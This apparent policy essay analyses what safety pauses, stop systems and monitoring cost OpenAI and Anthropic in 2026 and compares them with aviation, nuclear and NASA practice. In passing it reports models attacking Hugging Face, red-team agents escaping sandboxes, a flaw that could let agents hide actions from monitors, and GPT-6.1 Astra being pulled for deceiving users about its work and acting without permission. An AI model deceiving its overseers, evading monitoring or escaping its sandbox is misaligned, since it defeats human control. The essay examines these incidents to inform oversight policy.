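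If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request, so one fault can halt research until someone repairs it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this design already applied to frontier research in November and would extend to other research within days. OpenAI is accepting some needless stoppages so that models never run without a working way to stop them. It also checks constantly for models running outside the system, since Control Room can't stop those.

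### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI lost the most time after incidents. In July, after learning that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each research job before letting it resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 18, staff still had to move many jobs into more secure environments. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

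On August 18, the largest planned RL run was also on hold while staff used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, gives August 28 as the restart date. The hold lasted at least ten days, and longer if the run had been due to start before August 18.

OpenAI again halted the training and testing of its most capable models after the September incident. It said it resumed on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Accounts disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a wire report, has the agent reaching the internet on September 2, while OpenAI's own incident report gives September 20, according to TechSpot. The later date is almost certainly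 right, because a pause starting on September 2 would have lasted 29 days. OpenAI repeated the September 20 date in November, so the wire report may have dropped a zero.

The loss was greater than 11 days for the run in which the incident happened. OpenAI decided to start a new run rather than resume training that model, according to Mediafax.

Research continued elsewhere in the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports OpenAI's internal figures for the week after August 7, when it moved Astra into more secure environments. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Other models got 17.2 percent more, which offset about 85 percent of that drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been allocated about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

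In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. If keeping pace means completing experiments, OpenAI kept pace that month even though its largest planned run was on hold until the 28th.

The restrictions may still have slowed research. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human one, so the number of experiments might have risen even more without the restrictions. The computing power that moved from Astra to other models was probably doing less valuable work, or OpenAI would have used it that way already. Astra launched in early September, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the summer's pause would affect later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

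GPT-6.1 Astra was one of the releases OpenAI gave up, though for a separate reason. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of internal tests, in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further RL runs, so it didn't lose the expensive pretraining.

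At most part of the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra should be attributed to formality. The tests found that the model was bad, and Altman described the decision not to ship it as part of the normal course of business. A much less formal company could have run the same tests and made the same decision. Formality is to blame for a lost release when a review takes too long or rejects a model that was good enough.

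### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external tests of hacking skills and paused its higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks and tools in which models train, for several weeks. The pause did not cover all RL training. Earlier that month, Anthropic had argued, citing a 186-page risk report, that pausing its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held.

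A longer delay came in the autumn, which Anthropic doesn't attribute to any incident. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. At Los Alamos in 2004, teams judged that only about one in eight of the concerns they found was serious enough to fix before work restarted.

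Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). One reader asked in the comments whether the pause was just the normal gap between pretraining runs, when Anthropic would use its chips for later stages of training. The question is fair, since Anthropic had just finished training three models in four months. Another reader replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be a bad idea, because an employee would probably expose it. But even a real pause in pretraining could delay progress by much less than six weeks if Anthropic had other useful work for its chips and researchers.

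Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve the capabilities of future ones. Its researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. The delay sets them back a little over two days if the new model would make their work 20 percent faster, and a week if it would double their speed.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would change how the company works. At its recent pace of model development, its researchers would often still be waiting to use one model when the next was ready.

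### Repair, running costs and deliberate slowing

These delays are not all of the same kind. Some were spent on repairs that a more careful lab would have made earlier. Others recur for as long as a lab keeps the rule that causes them. In some cases, the delay was the purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must "slow down enough to navigate" a dangerous period safely.

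| Measure | Stated size | Main kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL pause after the July attack | Two weeks | Repair |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest RL run | Until August 28 | Repair and gathering evidence |
| OpenAI's halt after the September incident | 11 days | Repair |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Repair |
| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% more computing on the work it covers | Running cost |
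| OpenAI's safety cases and other new requirements | Slower releases, by an unstated amount | Running cost |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Deliberate slowing, partly to make repairs |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days for each model | Deliberate slowing |

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about a fifth of the 121 days between July 20, when it linked its models to the attack, and its statement on November 18. If the repairs last, that share will shrink every month, so it doesn't show that a careful lab would keep losing a fifth of its frontier RL training, even if formality caused all 25 days.

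The repairs may not all last. OpenAI had to stop again only two months after the July attack. A more capable model may find holes that its predecessor couldn't, so some of the repair time that looks like a one-off could recur with each new model.

The clearest ongoing demand is the computing power for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of that used for the inference being monitored. Inference is only part of an RL run, because the lab also needs computing power to adjust the model after each batch of attempts. If inference takes 60 percent of a run's computing power, monitoring adds 12 percent to the total. That would stretch a 60-day run to about 67 days, unless the lab had spare chips and paid more to use them.

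The cost to the whole company could be much smaller, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. Monitoring would add 2 percent to the total if it covers a tenth of that computing, and 10 percent if it covers half. OpenAI told The Register, a technology news site, that it won't pass the cost on to customers.

OpenAI admitted in November that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases", without saying by how much. The most useful figure would be the hours researchers spend writing safety cases and waiting for decisions, but the companies have said much less about those hours than about their pauses.

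Nearly all these figures come from the companies themselves, and both had reasons to emphasize how much time they lost. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, and Amodei presents Anthropic's delays as first steps toward the laws he wants. But Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and OpenAI was preparing to, so neither would want investors to think it was falling behind. The dates they give for stopping and restarting are safer to rely on than adjectives such as "great" and "very substantial".

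Deliberate slowing shouldn't count against formality, since a lab could impose a 14-day wait without writing any procedures or checking anything. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has argued that pacing should mean giving a lab enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than imposing a fixed delay. By her criterion, Anthropic's pretraining delay is better designed than its 14-day wait, because the company says it will extend the delay if its safeguards aren't ready.

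### What software can take over

Operating formality takes less of people's time if software does some of the work. Record-keeping is the easiest part to automate. OpenAI's guidelines call for storing transcripts of what agents do in a form nobody can alter, so researchers don't have to keep a log by hand. Software can also enforce fixed limits, such as by blocking a model from running for a job without a valid ID.

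Software is also well suited to watching for trouble. OpenAI's monitoring runs alongside the work, like the listeners on an aircraft carrier's landing network, so researchers don't wait for it unless it raises an alarm. If agents quadruple the number of experiments, the monitoring will need about four times as much computing power, which would be much easier to add than four times as many human reviewers. The monitoring will still use only about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it covers.

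Software can also test whether the other controls work. Before restarting on October 1, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and some agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI concluded that there was no route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity", though a more difficult one may exist.

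A lab can partly automate the decision to stop a run. According to The Insider, the monitor, an AI model, can end a job through Control Room. A mistaken stop usually wastes only time. Automation could also save more time than a faster switch. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its software detecting suspicious activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to resolve it, so a run could continue for an hour before the 35 seconds began. In the September incident, a reviewer with a working stop and the authority to use it could have ended the run within about 20 minutes.

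False alarms limit how far this can go. OpenAI's guidelines call for monitoring with high recall, which catches nearly all real problems but usually raises more false alarms. Suppose a system watches 2,000 jobs a day and raises a false alarm on one in 400. The people on call get five false alarms a day, which take two and a half hours if each takes half an hour. If the number of jobs quadruples, they need ten hours a day, which is more than one person's shift. The lab then has to hire more people or let software stop more jobs without human approval, and researchers lose time whenever the software stops a job by mistake. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

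People also have to check the monitoring. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. A monitoring model may share blind spots with the model it monitors. OpenAI's research has also found that monitoring a model's written reasoning doesn't catch all misbehavior and can cause the model to hide its intent.

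Approving a safety case is the step that software is least able to take over. A program can confirm that a case exists, that someone has approved it, and that the job uses only the tools it lists. The September run would have passed such a check even though its safety case contained a false assumption. Agents can test an assumption once someone questions it, and the proposed dissent report would make one person responsible for that questioning. The report will take a knowledgeable researcher days, and AI tools may not save much of that time if she still has to understand the run herself.

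## Can formality last under commercial competition?

A lab that delays a training run for checks pays the full cost of the delay, but the benefit is shared by everyone an accident might have harmed, including the lab's competitors. Suppose each of five labs could take a precaution that costs $1 billion and prevents an average of $2 billion in damage. The damage would fall equally on all five, because customers and lawmakers blame the whole industry for any accident. A lab that takes the precaution alone gets back only $400 million, so none of them takes it. If all five took it, each would pay $1 billion and avoid $2 billion in damage.

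Acting together would also cost labs less. If $700 million of the $1 billion comes from customers leaving for a faster rival, most of that loss disappears once every lab is equally slow. These figures exclude harm to people outside the industry, which a lab has little financial reason to count unless a court or a law makes it pay.

Competition mostly threatens precautions that protect people outside the lab, such as checking every route out of a sandbox before a hacking test. Labs have their own reasons to keep other precautions, since looking for programming errors in a large run saves them money and guarding their weights protects their secrets.

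Amodei thinks competition can also make labs more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that outsiders can see, but a job candidate can't easily tell whether a lab rehearses stopping a run.

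### Anthropic's pledge and its prospectus

In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. It removed that promise in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company replaced it with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases. It also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

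Kaplan was describing the incentive problem, and he also argued that one company's pause wouldn't make the world safer while the others kept moving fast. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, accepts that logic and finds it worrying because the promise disappeared without anyone having to act in bad faith.

A pledge to stop all development is about the hardest promise for a lab to keep under competition, so its removal is weak evidence about whether less demanding ones would last. Anthropic wouldn't need to drop a second-signature requirement for weight transfers to keep up with OpenAI. The company also went on delaying work by choice, though it had released itself from the obligation. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei said had probably lost it much of a several-month lead, and in the autumn it postponed a pretraining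 run.

Anthropic described the same pressure in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and also mentions lost revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft, in which the company said new models drive its revenue and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic also told investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

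Lawyers put every danger they can think of into a prospectus, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic's managers expect to fall behind. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the filing that the company won't pace the frontier on its own. That seems too strong, because Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it had already delayed a pretraining run for more than a month to protect its weights.

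Anthropic could afford to wait, with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But the Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes, reported that the company had agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages between $120 million and $180 million a day, whether or not the chips are in use. A lab that pauses a run can use the chips to serve customers, so it wouldn't waste the whole amount, but its managers will want to keep them busy.

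Investors didn't obviously punish the delay. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay in an essay. However, an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution.

### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports on 12 launches and resigned in the autumn of 2026, after three and a half years at the company. In an essay that Zvi quotes at length, he argued that a frontier lab should work like a nuclear plant or a busy airport, where backups and slow, careful preparation keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

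Robinson could have missed someone in a large company. But Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". He thought practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

Competition is only a partial excuse. Hiring ten reactor safety engineers would cost a frontier lab almost nothing by its standards and need not delay any training runs. If Robinson is right that OpenAI had none, that looks more like neglect than a response to rivals. Following the engineers' advice would take time, though, and a manager competing with other labs may not seek out people likely to slow her down.

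Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who agreed with Robinson, objected to releasing models with flaws the company knows about. He said this speeds up shipping but not learning. Rickover's program has a rule against "living with" deficiencies for much the same reason. Robinson didn't think careful operation would be enough, because he regards alignment as a scientific problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

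### Airlines and nuclear utilities

Airlines show that companies can compete hard while following strict operating rules. In 1978, Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes in the United States but left the safety rules in place. An airline still needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also approves its training. Before each flight, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground must agree that it can go safely. A cautious airline doesn't lose much by following these rules, because its rivals have to follow them too. From February 2009 to January 2025, US passenger airlines had no accident that killed more than one person.

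The system is weaker where the regulator relies on the company's own experts. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a new Airbus model, and Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, before regulators around the world grounded the rest.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, every nuclear utility could see that another company's mistake might close its own plants. Three Mile Island's owner couldn't restart the undamaged reactor next door until 1985. By the end of 1979, the utilities themselves had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes their dependence on one another in his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO's first president, Eugene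 Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral and had been the first captain of Nautilus. INPO's teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting.

Embarrassment alone wasn't always enough. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism helped force out the company's top executives only after that. Insurance also gives INPO some leverage, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Under federal law, if the damage from a reactor accident exceeds the owner's insurance, every other reactor operator has to contribute, up to a limit that is currently more than $150 million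 per reactor.

The utilities also had an advantage that AI labs lack. In 1979, most of them were local monopolies, so a utility that spent an extra month on repairs didn't lose its customers to a faster one. These monopolies could also pass the cost of safety on to their customers if state regulators approved.

Some states later introduced competition, and the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how commercial pressure can return. In late 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the plant shut for an inspection by the end of the year but let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had waited largely to spare the owner financial harm.

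| What helped the rules last | Airlines | Nuclear utilities | Frontier AI labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can stop work | Yes, the FAA | Yes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No US agency licenses training runs |
| Insurance | Insurers can price risk from a long accident record | Grades affect premiums, and operators share the cost of a major accident | Insurers may not be able to cover a catastrophe |
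| Shared reputation | Partly, since passengers can switch airlines | Strong | Partly, since customers can switch labs |
| Protection from faster rivals | The same rules bind competitors | Most were local monopolies in 1979 | None for a lab that waits alone |

AI labs share a reputation to some extent. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But a lab can also benefit from a rival's trouble. When OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi remarked that this left Anthropic in a strong position.

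Insurance for AI is further behind. Anthropic says the insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s. Congress responded in 1957 by limiting operators' liability and promising public money for damage beyond what private insurers would cover, and in 1975 it made operators share the cost. A similar arrangement for AI would give each lab a financial reason to care how its rivals run their tests, but a low limit on liability would weaken its incentive to protect the public.

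### Schedule pressure at NASA

Removing competitors wouldn't be enough to protect formality. NASA had no commercial rival for the space shuttle, but in 2003 its managers were trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. Some of them had a screensaver that counted down the days.

Insulating foam broke off a space shuttle's fuel tank during a launch in October 2002, and managers let two more shuttles launch before the investigation was complete. The second was Columbia, in January 2003. Foam struck its left wing soon after liftoff. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue them. On February 1, the damaged shuttle broke up during reentry, killing all seven astronauts.

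The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as examples of how to give safety staff real authority. In both, the people who set technical requirements aren't responsible for the schedule. The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority that would decide on every waiver of technical requirements and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA had begun studying the Navy's methods before the accident and had produced an interim report in 2002, but this hadn't changed who made the decisions at NASA.

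Neither of the two leading AI labs has separated safety decisions from schedule pressure as fully as the Navy has. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a research leader is among those who approve a run, although the head of safety can veto it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on risk assessments before more powerful training runs, but he is also a founder. Either official may be willing to stop a run, but the Navy's arrangement depends less on such willingness because its technical authorities have less to lose when a ship is late.

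### Proposals for common rules

Amodei wants Congress to put every frontier lab under the same rules. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists his five principles:

- Labs would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
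- Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set capability thresholds that labs couldn't cross without matching improvements in safety.

The first two would make starting a frontier run and starting internal deployment formal steps by law. They would also address the incentive problem, because a lab couldn't gain customers by skipping a review that its rivals had to complete. The waiting period also addresses that problem, though it doesn't require any checks.

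On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that labs should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold, starting with evidence that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

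OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore stay within the limits while its model became much better at hacking. OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

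Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It resembles INPO, but INPO has every US nuclear utility as a member and a regulator behind it. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to delay products may be illegally restricting competition. In September, Amodei called for voluntary cooperation under a legal waiver from the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. The labs would face less legal risk in agreeing on how to check a sandbox than in agreeing on when to launch a model.

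Labs have begun to try some of these remedies, including embedded evaluators. In September, Amodei and Altman pledged to give outsiders employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi points out that the projects are short, that the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo's team of six will have four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

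The pilots may find serious problems in the models, but they are a poor substitute for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who work permanently at each power plant and can watch how the staff run it. An evaluator would need the same kind of access to learn whether OpenAI's staff stop a run within 30 minutes of a serious alarm.

### Objections to the proposals

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its voluntary delay, because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. They can't verify the 14-day wait either, since Anthropic hasn't promised to publish a record of which jobs used the new model. The blog accepts that the company probably postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator could check the rest with little effort by reading the logs, at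 least within one company. Checking a foreign lab would be much harder. According to InvestmentNews' *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*, Anthropic has acknowledged that AI development is less visible than a weapons program and uses widely available materials.

Labs could also comply with a law on paper without changing how they work. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He worries that any company could write a required risk report that looked thorough and changed nothing. A regulator could reduce this risk by not only reading a lab's documents but also watching it carry out a launch or a practice stop, as the Navy's examiners do with a crew.

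Other critics think the rules would protect the companies proposing them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that large labs can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules. He also objects that Amodei doesn't say who would control the regulators. The law Amodei proposes would exempt smaller companies, but Tech Trenches argues that a lab trying to reach the frontier would face the same overhead as Anthropic with a fraction of the money.

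Anthropic's lobbying gives these critics some support. A draft bill it had been promoting to Congress leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, but Amodei now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

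Strict rules don't always keep newcomers out. Many new airlines started after 1978 under the same safety rules as the old ones, though most later failed. In AI, the risk that regulation entrenches established companies depends a good deal on what the law requires. Almost any company could afford to have two people check where model weights are being sent, but a license that took a year to obtain could put a small company out of business.

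The objection about China is that an American law would slow only American labs. Amodei says they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese labs. If a new model would double researchers' speed, a 90-day wait to use it would set a lab back 45 days, and four such waits would use up a six-month lead if Chinese labs kept their current pace. If the new model made the work only 20 percent faster, each wait would set the lab back 15 days, and it would take 12 waits to use up the same lead. The lead may already be smaller than six months. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index in November.

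Other critics consider Amodei's plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build such systems first. He would combine his rules with tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips.

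The China objection is much stronger against long compulsory waits than against operating formality. Testing a sandbox's connections might take a day, and a second check on a weight transfer might take an hour. Careful handling of weights also protects the American lead, because a foreign lab that stole a finished model would catch up immediately.
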